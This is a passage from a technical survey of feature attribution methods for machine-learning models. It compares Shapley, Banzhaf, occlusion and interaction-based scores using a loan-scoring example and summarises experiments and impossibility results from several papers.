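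The same theorem holds for any starting scores, including exact Banzhaf values. In the example with the ignored feature, the additive repair reduces their squared distance to the Shapley values from 208 to 52. The repair therefore turns correct Banzhaf values into rough estimates of Shapley values. An analyst who wants shares of the gap would do better to estimate the Shapley values directly.

Jethani and colleagues measured how much the correction helps by comparing the network's estimates with those of KernelSHAP after it had run long enough to converge. The figures are average distances, so lower is better:

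| Use of the correction | Census data (12 features) | Bankruptcy data (96 features) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0501 | 0.0408 |
| Only after training | 0.0406 | 0.0407 |
| During and after training | 0.0229 | 0.0295 |

Correcting only the finished network's output made almost no difference on the bankruptcy data. The correction shifts all 96 scores by the same amount, so it can't fix errors that differ from feature to feature. Applying the correction during training helped much more on both data sets. Penalising the network for missing the total, instead of correcting its output, generally made the estimates less accurate.

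A developer who wants to monitor the network should record the shortfall before correcting it, because the corrected total is always exact.

For images, Jethani and colleagues left out the correction and reported that the explanations were still good. They judged these by removing or keeping the highest-scoring regions and checking whether the classifier's answer changed. Such tests depend only on the order of the regions, so adding the same amount to every score would not have changed the results.

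## Testing the scores: ranking features and predicting changes

People often use attributions to rank features or to predict how changing a feature will affect the output. Neither use requires the scores to sum exactly to the prediction, and anyone who can run the model can check the results. In tests, scores that do sum exactly often do badly at both. In several of these tests, however, the poor results come from the baseline or the value function, and scores without an exact sum would do no better.

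### Shapley and Banzhaf rankings on tree models

Karczmarz and colleagues tested the hypothesis that Shapley and Banzhaf values put the features of a tree model in the same order. They trained two models on each of four data sets. One was a boosted ensemble of 100 or 250 trees with at most 4 to 10 levels, and the other was a single tree that could grow to between 10 and 100 levels. For each prediction, they counted how many swaps it takes to turn the Shapley order of the top features into the Banzhaf order. These are the average numbers of swaps:

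| Data set (number of columns) | Boosted trees, top 3 | Boosted trees, top 10 | Single tree, top 3 | Single tree, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (13) | 0.02 | 1.05 | 0.08 | 1.73 |
| Health survey (79) | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 4.33 |
| Health insurance (14) | 0.02 | 0.73 | 1.10 | 6.79 |
| Flight delays (647) | 0.23 | 3.08 | 0.84 | 6.39 |

On three of the boosted models, the two methods' top ten features differed by about one swap or less. An average difference of 0.02 in the top three features means the methods disagreed about them on at most one prediction in 50. When the researchers averaged the absolute scores over all predictions, both methods ranked the same 20 features highest, in the same order, for each of these models.

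The results differ on the single trees. On the insurance tree, it took an average of 6.79 swaps to turn one ranking into the other. Two random orders of ten features take about 7.1 on average, so the two rankings were about as different as random ones. Karczmarz and colleagues attribute this to rounding errors in the Shapley values. Two programs for computing the same Shapley values gave very different scores for one case on this tree. On the artificial, unbalanced tree where rounding errors overwhelm the Shapley values, the Banzhaf errors stayed negligible. The Banzhaf calculation is more stable because it tracks one number for each branch, while the Shapley calculation needs a separate number for every subset size. It is also faster, taking 14 minutes on the deep flight-delay tree, compared with more than five hours for the SHAP library.

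Rounding errors probably don't explain all of the disagreement, because the two methods diverge more as interactions involve more features. A boosted tree with four levels can't produce an interaction among more than four features, but a path through a 60-level tree can involve all 14 insurance columns. Separating the effect of rounding from the effect of interactions would require repeating the Shapley calculation with more precise numbers, which the experiment didn't do.

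Karczmarz and colleagues also prove that, in one idealised case, the choice of weights doesn't affect how features rank for the whole model. In this case, all features are yes/no, every combination is equally common, and each feature always moves the output in the same direction. If the analyst removes a feature by averaging over its two values, the feature's mean absolute score is half the average change from switching it, however the subsets are weighted. In the loan example, switching income changes the output by 20, 20, 20 or 80 points, an average of 35, so income's mean absolute score is 17.5. History and collateral each get 12.5. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, Shapley, Banzhaf and occlusion all give these mean scores, although their scores for a single applicant can differ.

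With large models, a ranking also depends on how well a program estimates the scores. Liu and colleagues, who estimate Banzhaf values by regression, compared the estimated order of the top 20% of features with the exact Banzhaf order. Their method came closest, especially on data sets with many features, and held up best when they added a little random noise to the model's outputs. The method that estimates each marginal contribution separately did worst under noise, probably because every contribution is a difference between two noisy outputs. These results help in choosing a Banzhaf program, but they don't show whether the Banzhaf order is better than the Shapley order.

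### Ranking features by how well they recover the prediction

Comparing two rankings doesn't show which is better. For that, Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, used a measure based on recovering the prediction. They sort the features by the absolute size of their scores, reveal them one at a time, and record how far the expected output still is from the full prediction. The measure is the sum of these errors:

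$$\text{recovery error} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \bigl|v(N) - v(S_k)\bigr|,$$

where Sₖ contains the k features with the largest absolute scores. A lower number is better. For the loan applicant, revealing income first gives outputs of 520, 520 and 600, so the errors are 80, 80 and 0, a total of 160. Revealing history, then collateral, then income gives 100, 80 and 0, a total of 180. Only the order matters, so multiplying all the scores by a positive number has no effect. Kwon and Zou use this to argue that efficiency isn't essential for ranking.

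Kwon and Zou's WeightedSHAP lets the weights on subset sizes vary, whereas the Shapley value weights all sizes equally. It calculates a feature's average marginal contribution for each subset size, tries several weightings of those averages, and keeps the one that does best on a measure the user has chosen. In the main experiments it chose among 13 weightings, including the Shapley weights and weightings that count only a feature's contribution when it is added first or last. Of the 13, only the Shapley weights guarantee that the attributions sum exactly to the prediction.

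They tried this on a linear model with 100 features, each pair having a correlation of 0.6:

| Weighting | Recovery error | Error in estimating the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Last contribution only | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| Shapley | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| Learned weights | 0.77 | 7.90 |

The last contribution is an occlusion score with the missing feature averaged out. Kwon and Zou found it the most informative contribution but also the hardest to estimate accurately, and the learned weights are a compromise between informativeness and accurate estimation.

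The figure of 0.77 is less impressive than it looks, because the method chose its weights to minimise the same recovery error. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that it can't do worse than the Shapley value on that measure if the Shapley weights are among the options. They provide better evidence by measuring, on eight data sets, how accurately the revealed features predicted the true outcomes, which they had not tuned for. On an aerofoil data set, the learned ranking reached a squared error of 0.53 with ten features, and the Shapley ranking never got that low. On a fraud data set, the learned ranking reached an AUC (a measure of classification accuracy, where 1 is perfect) of 0.995 with 14 features, and the Shapley ranking stayed below that. These measures are still related to the recovery error, because both involve revealing features in the same way.

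Kwon and Zou write that a weighted average of this kind keeps all the Shapley axioms except efficiency. This is true for fixed weights, but choosing the weights to suit each model also breaks linearity.

The recovery measure also favours occlusion, most clearly with two features. Revealing only the first feature leaves an error of |v(N) − v({1})|, which is the absolute occlusion score of the second. Revealing the feature with the larger absolute occlusion score first therefore gives the smallest error, so no other ranking can beat occlusion's.

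For example, suppose a model computes 1.5x₁ + x₂ from two inputs with an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. For x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 2, the output is 0.5 and the Shapley values are −2.7 and 3.2, so the second input ranks first. But guessing the output from the first input alone gives −2.1, which is off by 2.6, while guessing from the second alone gives 3.8, which is off by 3.3. Kwon and Zou would therefore call the Shapley order wrong. The Banzhaf values are also −2.7 and 3.2, since the two methods always agree when there are two features. Changing the order therefore requires moving the weights towards occlusion, because giving up the guarantee of an exact total is not enough.

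### Choosing which features to keep

Analysts also use Shapley values to decide which features a model should have. In this use, the value function measures how well a model performs with only the features in S, and the analyst keeps the few features with the highest scores. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) argue in *Shapley values for feature selection* that efficiency is the wrong property for this purpose, because it makes the scores divide up the performance of the full model when the aim is to find a smaller one.

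The mismatch is clearest when adding a feature can make a model worse. Suppose a lender scores its models by accuracy minus a penalty for each feature. The model with income and history scores 70, but the model with all three features scores 60. The Shapley values sum to 60, so they divide up the score of a model the lender shouldn't choose. Fryer and colleagues point out that adding a feature can also worsen a model's score under common selection criteria such as the Akaike information criterion.

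Their other examples don't need a penalty. In one, three passengers share a taxi, and the fare is 3, 7 or 10 depending on which passenger in the car lives furthest along the route. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6, a sensible way to split the fare. But a driver who wants the largest fare needs only the third passenger, because adding the other two doesn't raise the fare.

In the other example, players 2 and 3 are worth 7 each alone and 7 together. Player 1 is worth nothing alone but raises any group that contains another player to 10. The best pair therefore includes player 1, but the scores suggest otherwise:

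| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total | Value of the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Banzhaf | 2.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 10.75 | 7 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 |

The Banzhaf values don't sum to 10, and they still lead to the wrong pair. Occlusion gets this case right because it measures what each player adds to the others, but relying on it would mean dropping both copies of a duplicated feature.

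Fryer and colleagues then ran simulations in which they knew the right answer. In one, the outcome is the sum of three inputs plus noise, and a fourth input, Z, is the same sum with different noise. Z adds no useful information to the other three. But the Shapley values for explained variance are 0.26 for Z and 0.16 for each of the others, so keeping the top three would drop one of the real causes. Z also had the highest average absolute SHAP score in a boosted tree model, with 1.4 against 1.1 for the others.

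A third method, SAGE, gave Z a score of 1 and the others 4 each. SAGE also uses Shapley values, and its scores sum exactly to a total, but that total is the reduction in a trained model's prediction error. Fryer and colleagues compared SAGE with SHAP in three simulations. SHAP ranked the features badly in all three, while SAGE ranked them well in two and failed in the third, a version of the example with player 1. An exact total can't explain the difference in their results, because both methods have one, but they divide different quantities.

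### What a score says about a small change

An applicant may want to know whether earning slightly more would help. Suppose the lender's model uses only income, now as an amount in dollars. The baseline applicant earns $30,000, and the applicant in question earns $60,000 and scores 600. Here are three possible models, each made of straight lines between the incomes shown:

| Model | Output at $30,000 | At $55,000 | At $60,000 | At $65,000 | Income's score | Effect of earning $1,000 more |
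|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 500 | 590 | 600 | 610 | 100 | +2 |
| Q | 700 | 590 | 600 | 610 | −100 | +2 |
| R | 500 | 610 | 600 | 590 | 100 | −2 |

With one feature, efficiency requires the score to equal the prediction minus the baseline output, so the score contains no information about the slope at $60,000. Income gets 100 points in both P and R, but earning more helps under P and hurts under R. P and Q treat this applicant identically for any income between $55,000 and $65,000, but their scores for income have opposite signs. If the output at $30,000 were 600, income would get 0 even though a small raise would still change the prediction.

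Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. For any model behaviour near the input and any score for the feature, they construct a model that has both. The model follows the chosen behaviour near the input and a straight line further away, with the line's slope set so that the average output over the baseline gives the required score.

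For several features, they add up one such function per feature. The proof needs the scores to have an exact total and to be linear in a narrow sense. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature must get the score it would get from its own function alone. Linearity and the null-feature rule together imply this. The score of feature j is then

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)],$$

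where fⱼ is the feature's own function and the average is over the baseline.

The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and has to decide between two descriptions of the model, such as "more income helps" and "more income hurts". The specificity of the user's rule is the probability of accepting the first description when it is true, in the worst case over all such models. The sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, again in the worst case. For any method that meets the two conditions and any rule for reading its scores,

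$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Ignoring the scores and tossing a coin gives 1/2 for both, which already reaches this limit. P and R show why no rule can do better. Income gets 100 points in both, so a rule that answers "helps" with probability p after seeing that score is right with probability p for P and 1 − p for R, and these probabilities always sum to 1.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with straight lines elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. The theorem doesn't cover linear models, which most methods describe correctly. The proof covers continuous inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to features with more than a few distinct values. It doesn't cover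 the original loan example, where a feature is either present or absent. If such a model had no interactions, each score would be exactly the effect of losing the feature.

The theorem is about the worst case, so SHAP scores may still help predict changes, but the scores alone don't guarantee correct predictions. Users have relied on them as if there were a guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

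They blame the exact total as well as the reliance on a distant baseline, but their proof also applies to Banzhaf and occlusion scores if the analyst removes features by substituting the same baseline. The models in the proof have no interactions, so every semivalue gives the same scores as the Shapley value. For P, Q and R, for example, Banzhaf and occlusion also give income 100, −100 and 100. To avoid the problem, a score has to compare the input with something near it.

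The gradient does this. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, it always identifies whether the output is sensitive to a feature. In P and R it correctly gives 2 and −2 points per $1,000. For larger changes it can fail too, because it contains no information about where the line bends.

### How often the sign is wrong

Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the average case, using the one-feature models axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1, the attribution and the slope have different signs with a probability between 25% and 50%. So even for these simple models, someone who reads a positive score as "increase this feature" would be wrong at least a quarter of the time.

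Their proof also requires the average of x to be 0, a condition missing from the stated result. With n = 2, if half of the reference values are 0.8 and half are −0.8, the sign is wrong about 31% of the time. If all of them are 0.8, the average of x² is the same, but the sign is wrong only about 2% of the time, because the baseline is now close to the input and on the same side of zero. This difference supports the view that distance from the baseline is the main problem.

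Their experiments used trained networks, which need not resemble the worst case. They took five tables of data (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image collections, and trained ten networks on each from different random starting points. They drew 20 test examples from each data set and used them for all ten networks. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of an example, changed one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on each copy.

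One task was to decide whether increasing or decreasing the feature would raise the output more. The other was to decide whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that changing the feature made the output vary more than it did in 80% of comparison cases. The researchers tried 40 thresholds for converting each score into an answer and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

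SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Integrated Gradients generally worked better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with one that set every feature to zero, but both were often close to chance. On tabular data, three local methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, and LIME fitted close to the input) sometimes did much better, but they failed in many other cases. SmoothGrad averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. On images, all the methods were close to chance.

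The image results are weak evidence about efficiency, since methods with and without an exact total failed alike. The researchers treated each pixel as a feature, and changing one pixel by at most a tenth of its range probably has little effect on most networks, so there may have been little for any method to find. They also had to approximate the scores, using 20 steps for Integrated Gradients and blocks of pixels for SHAP. The networks were small by current standards, and the results don't show how the methods behave on today's large models, although the theorem applies to those too.

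Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs, as they did to find the right answers for their own tests. They show that this can detect sensitivity with a known probability if there is a limit to how fast the output can change. In their example, the output changes by no more than the input does, and the user wants to detect a 1% change in the output when ten features change by up to 5%. About 20,000 runs detect it more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a single feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detection after five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so the method works best for questions about one or two features.

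### Why a local score can't have an exact total

P and Q also show that a score can't both depend only on the model's behaviour near the input and sum to the gap. Between $55,000 and $65,000, both models return 480 points plus 2 for every $1,000. A score that depends only on this shared formula must be the same for P and Q, but to sum to the gap it must be 100 for one and −100 for the other.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove this for piecewise-linear models in general. These models, which include many neural networks, divide the possible inputs into regions and follow one linear formula in each. With D features, each formula has D + 1 numbers (D slopes and a constant), but an attribution has only D scores. Two different formulas must therefore share the same scores, and nobody can recover both outputs from them. Their definition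 of completeness is looser than efficiency because it allows any fixed rule for recovering the output, not just a sum. The conflict disappears in special cases, such as when the network has no constants or when the input and baseline are in the same region.

They illustrate the cost of an exact total with a model that returns x₁ + 3x₂ if both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ if both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives these scores:

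| Input | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Slopes at the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 and 1 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 and 1 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 10 | 6 | 3 and 1 |

All three inputs follow the same formula, in which x₁ matters three times as much as x₂, but the feature with the larger score changes from one row to the next. This happens because the scores include contributions from the first part of the path, where x₂ had the larger slope. Srinivas and Fleuret call the first two rows counter-intuitive. The scores in those rows are a reasonable account of how the output grew from 0 to 6, but they would mislead someone deciding which feature to change next.

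Srinivas and Fleuret propose keeping the local scores and adding separate scores for the constants, known as biases, inside the network. For a network built from the common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i} x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{k} b_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k},$$

where the bₖ are the biases. For the applicant earning $60,000, income gets 60 × 2 = 120 points under both P and Q, and the biases together get the other 480. The total is exact, but it is the full output of 600 and not the gap of 100.

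This satisfies both requirements by allowing more than one score per feature, but it doesn't always make the features' own scores more useful. In a one-feature model that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the feature's score at an input of 2 is still 0, as with a plain gradient, and the whole output goes to one of the biases. In a loan decision, 480 points would go to a bias, which the applicant can't change.

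For images, the researchers combine these scores into one picture called FullGrad. They first take absolute values and rescale the layers, so the picture's values no longer sum to the output. They acknowledge that no single picture can meet both requirements.

### Tests that take a total for granted

The design of a measure of attribution quality can favour one side of the argument. Some measures, such as Kwon and Zou's and the patch counts that Chang and colleagues reported in 2025, reveal or delete features in order of their scores, so they depend only on the ranking. Other measures use the size of the scores and assume that the scores add up.

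**Sensitivity-n** requires that the scores of any n features sum to the drop in output from removing all n together. If n is the number of features in the model, this is efficiency. If n is 1, each score must equal the feature's occlusion score. In the loan example, sensitivity-1 requires scores of 80, 80 and 80, while sensitivity-3 requires a sum of 100, so no set of scores can satisfy both.

**Infidelity** turns the same idea into an average error. In its simplest form, the tester removes random groups of features R and compares the sum of their scores with the actual drop:

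$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_R\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i \in R}\phi_i - \bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus R)\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The result depends on which groups the tester removes. These are the values for the loan example, where lower is better:

| Groups removed | Shapley (40, 30, 30) | Banzhaf (35, 25, 25) | Occlusion (80, 80, 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 2,200 | 2,692 | 0 |
| All three together | 0 | 225 | 19,600 |
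| All seven possible groups equally often | 1,257 | 1,771 | 4,743 |

Removing everything at once tests only the total, so any method with an exact total gets a perfect result. Removing one feature at a time always gives occlusion a perfect result. Even in the last row, which uses all seven groups, the scores with the lowest infidelity don't sum to the exact total. They are 52.5 for income and 42.5 each for history and collateral, which sum to 137.5. This happens because infidelity is based on the assumption that the effects of removing features add up, which is false in a model with interactions. A paper that reports infidelity should therefore also report how the researchers chose the groups.

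Srinivas and Fleuret found that, for several attribution methods, blacking out the highest-scoring pixels changed a network's output about as much as blacking out random ones, because scattered black dots disrupt the network. They then removed the lowest-scoring pixels instead, and the output changed least when FullGrad chose the pixels. FullGrad did badly on another test, which turns a handwritten 8 into a 3 by removing the pixels that count towards 8 and against 3, because it discards the signs of the scores. Keeping the signs improved its result on that test but worsened its results on the others.

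A more direct test is to build models whose contributions are known in advance. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, generated 2,000 formulas, each a sum of separate terms, and compared the terms with the scores from SHAP, LIME and three other methods. They also tested models trained on real data, where SHAP did best on every data set. On three tabular data sets, SHAP's average error (the cosine distance, where 0 means the scores are proportional to the true contributions) was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. All the methods got worse with more features and with more or larger interactions.

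This test is much easier to pass for a method whose scores sum exactly to the prediction. If a term involves two features, Carmichael and Scheirer add the two scores and compare the sum with the whole term, so they don't test how the method divides the term between the features. When no two terms share a feature, exact SHAP scores must pass, because efficiency, linearity and the null-feature rule guarantee the right subtotal for each term. SHAP's errors must therefore come mostly from estimation. Exact Banzhaf values would fail for a term that needs three features at once, because they leave a quarter of it unassigned.

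The conditional version of SHAP did worse than the ordinary one. This surprised the researchers, but the conditional version can credit a feature just because it is correlated with another.

They also examined whether methods whose scores sum more closely to the model's prediction have more accurate scores. The rank correlation between closeness and accuracy was 1.0 for a network trained on criminal-justice data but only 0.2 for an additive model of credit risk. Both correlations are rough because each is based on only four or five methods, but the low one fits the many examples of scores that have the right total and are wrong individually.

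### What the tests leave out about readers

Carmichael and Scheirer distinguish tests that involve people from those that only compare numbers. All the experiments above only compare numbers, so they can't settle whether people understand scores better when they sum to the gap. Carmichael and Scheirer cite earlier studies in which data scientists trusted interpretability tools too much or misunderstood their output, which suggests that correct scores are not enough.

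An experiment on this could use the loan example. Half of the participants would see the Shapley values of 40, 30 and 30, and the other half would see the occlusion scores of 80 each. Both groups would know that the applicant scores 600, and would have to predict the score after certain changes. If they simply subtract the numbers they see, they will give these answers:

| Features lost | Actual score | Answer from Shapley values | Answer from occlusion scores |
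|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | 520 | 570 | 520 |
| History and collateral | 520 | 540 | 440 |
| All three | 500 | 500 | 360 |

The occlusion group would correctly predict the effect of losing one feature but be badly wrong about losing several. The Shapley group would be wrong about losing one feature, closer for two and right for three. Participants might learn not to subtract if told what the scores mean, so the experiment should include groups with and without an explanation.

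## Listing interactions as separate terms

An attribution can keep the exact total without dividing joint effects if it lists a separate term for each feature and each group of features. For the loan applicant, the terms are 20 points for income, 20 for history and collateral together, and 60 for all three together, which sum to 100. The last two are interaction terms, which single-feature scores have to divide among the features in each group.

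### The full list

The model's output for any combination of features is the baseline's 500 points plus every line whose features are all present. To find how far the output falls when features are removed, a reader adds up every line that names any of them. This gives the correct 80 points for removing collateral alone and for removing both history and collateral, because the same two lines drop out in each case.

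Subtracting the terms of the smaller groups, as before, is the same as adding up v for all the subsets inside the group with alternating signs:

$$m(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,v(S).$$

The term for all three loan features is 100 − (20 + 20 + 20) + (20 + 0 + 0) = 60. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) cites a proof that, if each term counts only when all its features are present, no other values for the terms reproduce the model's output for every subset of features.

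With d features there can be 2ᵈ − 1 terms, which is 7 for the loan, 1,023 for ten features and more than a million for 20, but many may be negligible. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) confirmed an earlier finding that most terms in well-trained neural networks are close to zero. The lender that gives 100 points for meeting all ten requirements needs only one term. Finding the terms that matter can still take a lot of computation, because without some knowledge of the model's structure the analyst may have to run the model on every subset of features.

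### Starting from the other end

The list above starts from the baseline and adds features. An analyst can equally well start from the applicant and remove them, recording the drop for each group and subtracting the terms of the smaller groups inside it. Il Idrissi and colleagues call the value function for these drops the dual of the original one. It gives a very different list:

| Group | Built up from the baseline | Taken down from the applicant |
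|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 80 |
| History | 0 | 80 |
| Collateral | 0 | 80 |
| Income and history | 0 | −60 |
| Income and collateral | 0 | −60 |
| History and collateral | 20 | −80 |
| All three | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

For example, removing income and history together lowers the score by 100 points, while the two separate drops sum to 160, so the pair's term is −60. Removing history, collateral, or both lowers the score by 80 points, so the term for that pair is −80. The negative term removes the double counting and doesn't mean that the two features work against each other.

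Both lists reproduce all eight outputs exactly. A line in the built-up list counts when all its features are present, while a line in the taken-down list counts when at least one is. An applicant with only an income gets 80 − 60 − 60 + 60 = 20 points from the taken-down list, as before. If a lender requires both history and collateral for its 100 points, the built-up list has one line and the taken-down list has three (100, 100 and −100). If either feature is enough, the built-up list has three lines and the taken-down list has one.

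The main difficulty with listing interactions is that two analysts with the same model, applicant and baseline can report 20 and 80 for income without either making a mistake. Using an average as the baseline doesn't help. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 522.5 and the gap is 77.5. The single-feature terms are 17.5, 12.5 and 12.5 when the analyst adds features to the baseline, but 40 each when the analyst removes them from the applicant.

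Both lists give the same Shapley and Banzhaf values. Splitting the taken-down terms equally gives income 80 − 30 − 30 + 20 = 40, its usual Shapley value, and the Banzhaf fractions give 80 − 30 − 30 + 15 = 35. The values match because reversing the direction turns a feature's contribution to one subset into its contribution to the complementary subset, and both rules give those two subsets the same weight. This is an argument for single-feature scores like these, since nobody has to justify a choice of direction. Occlusion scores do depend on the direction, because they are the first three lines of the taken-down list.

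### Stopping at pairs

A common way to shorten the list is to allow lines only for single features and pairs. With 20 features that leaves 210 lines. But the loan's 60 points for all three features then have no line, so the method has to divide them after all. Several methods do this, with different results:

| Method, up to pairs | Income | History | Collateral | Income, history | Income, collateral | History, collateral | Total |
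|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Faith-Shap | 10 | −10 | −10 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 5 | −15 | −15 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 85 |
| Shapley interaction index | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 210 |

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, add the features in a random order and give each term involving more than two features to the last two of them to arrive. Averaged over all orders, each pair in the group gets an equal share, so the 60 points become 20 for each of the three pairs. Single features are below the cap and keep their own terms, so income still has 20 and the other two features have 0.

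*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) adds terms for pairs of features to KernelSHAP's weighted fit. For the loan, the fit is exact with no features and with all three, and is off by 10 points for each of the six subsets in between. Shapley–Taylor is exact for single features and off by 20 points for each pair. The squared errors total 600 for Faith-Shap, 1,200 for Shapley–Taylor and 8,800 for ordinary Shapley values.

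Tsai and colleagues also define Faith-Banzhaf, which satisfies a version of 2-efficiency but does not guarantee that its scores sum to the exact total. The last row of the table shows an older index whose single-feature scores are the Shapley values. These already sum to the gap, so adding the pair scores counts the same points again.

Tsai and colleagues argue that Shapley–Taylor favours the largest groups it allows. In their example, eleven people work on a task that needs at least two. A group of s ≥ 2 people produces s units, minus p for every pair. With p = 0.2, the whole team produces 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. Shapley–Taylor then gives 0 to every person and every pair. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the formula.

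Faith-Shap is clearly more informative there, but its smaller terms are harder to check. In the loan example, it gives history −10, although adding a clean history never lowers the score. For the lender with ten requirements, it gives each requirement about −14.5 points and each of the 45 pairs about +5.5. These sum to 100, but an applicant would reasonably conclude that meeting a requirement does harm. Shapley–Taylor gives each requirement 0, which is what a requirement adds alone, and each pair about 2.2. Shapley–Taylor is safer for someone who will read the list line by line.

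### Adding features and pairs in order

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, keep the list short in a different way. Their method, iBreakDown, ranks individual feature effects and pairwise interaction terms by absolute size. It then works down the ranking, adding each feature or pair whose features have not been used yet, and records how much the average output changes at each step. Because the steps lead from the baseline to the prediction, the changes sum exactly to the difference between them.

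In one example, a random forest predicts a 96.4% chance of survival for a two-year-old boy travelling second class on the Titanic, 55.6 percentage points above its average prediction. If the explanation lists only single features, their contributions depend on the order in which they are considered. In one order, second class lowers his chances by 6.6 points and his age then raises them by 81.2. In another, age raises them by 26.6 points and second class by 48. Being male lowers them by 19 points in both. iBreakDown instead gives age and class a joint contribution of +53.5 points, which leaves only about +2 for being male.

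A step for a pair combines the effects of both features with their interaction, and larger interactions are credited to whatever enters last. In the loan example, income alone and the history–collateral interaction are both worth 20 points, so either could enter first. Whichever does gets 20 points, and the other gets 80. An analyst who uses this method should try another order before relying on the result.

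### Models with readable terms

Another option is to build the model itself from main effects and pairwise interactions. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used model of this kind, adds up a curve for each feature and a surface for each selected pair. The terms sum exactly to the prediction, with no need to estimate them afterwards.

However, restricting the model to single and pair terms changes its outputs. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the closest such model is off by 7.5 points on every loan output. Its terms for our applicant would sum exactly to 592.5, instead of the original model's 600.

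Choosing the terms also requires a convention, because different sets of curves and surfaces can give the same predictions. If either history or collateral is enough for 100 points, we could write the model as a curve for each feature and a surface that subtracts the overlap, or as a single surface with no curves. The usual convention is functional ANOVA, in which each term contains only what terms with fewer features can't express. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) extends the explicit form of functional ANOVA to continuous features that depend on one another.

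*Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026) avoids the restriction with MJBoost, a model that can combine up to 12 features in one component. Its structure makes it fast to calculate the main effects, the pair terms and one remainder for all larger interactions. Across 35 regression tasks, MJBoost was significantly more accurate than EBM on 21 and less accurate on 2, though it took nearly twice as much computing time.

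### How much interaction real models show

Gosiewska and Biecek ran iBreakDown on 28 data sets with yes/no outcomes. They trained a random forest and three boosted models on each, with trees of one, two or three levels, and explained 50 predictions per model, or 5,600 in all. They write that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions. But the counts they print for the individual data sets add up to 2,036, or 36%:

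| Model | Explanations with an interaction (of 1,400) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, one level | 205 | 15% |
| Boosted trees, two levels | 466 | 33% |
| Boosted trees, three levels | 650 | 46% |
| Random forest | 715 | 51% |

The first row should be zero, because one-level trees use one feature each and their sum can't contain an interaction. Gosiewska and Biecek blame correlations in the data for the nonzero values. Correlations can have this effect if the value function averages over cases that share the known values. Suppose a model adds two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. If both features are 2, the prediction is 4, but knowing either one alone gives an expected output of 3. The pair's term is then 4 − 3 − 3 = −2, even though the model has no interaction.

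The output scale can also cause interactions, since a model that is additive in log-odds has interactions in probability. An interaction in the list may therefore come from the choice of value function or scale.

More recent work measures how strong interactions are. In the MJBoost models, main effects accounted for a median of 95% of the variance of the predictions, pairs of features for 5.7% and larger groups for 0.8%. Ferrere and colleagues also found that single-feature and pair terms often captured most of the variance. *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) reports that, in a neural network that predicts how much light snow reflects, no pair accounted for more than about 3% of the variance.

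These small shares can be misleading because variance is a squared quantity. A 0.8% share of the variance corresponds to about 9% of the standard deviation of the predictions. In Cheon and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the larger groups raised prediction error by a median of 4.1%, and by more than 250% on four tasks.

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, reports much higher figures. Oh compared each feature's effect alone with its effect when all the other features are present, and counted the difference as interaction. Across six data sets and six types of model, interaction made up 42–79% of the total effect.

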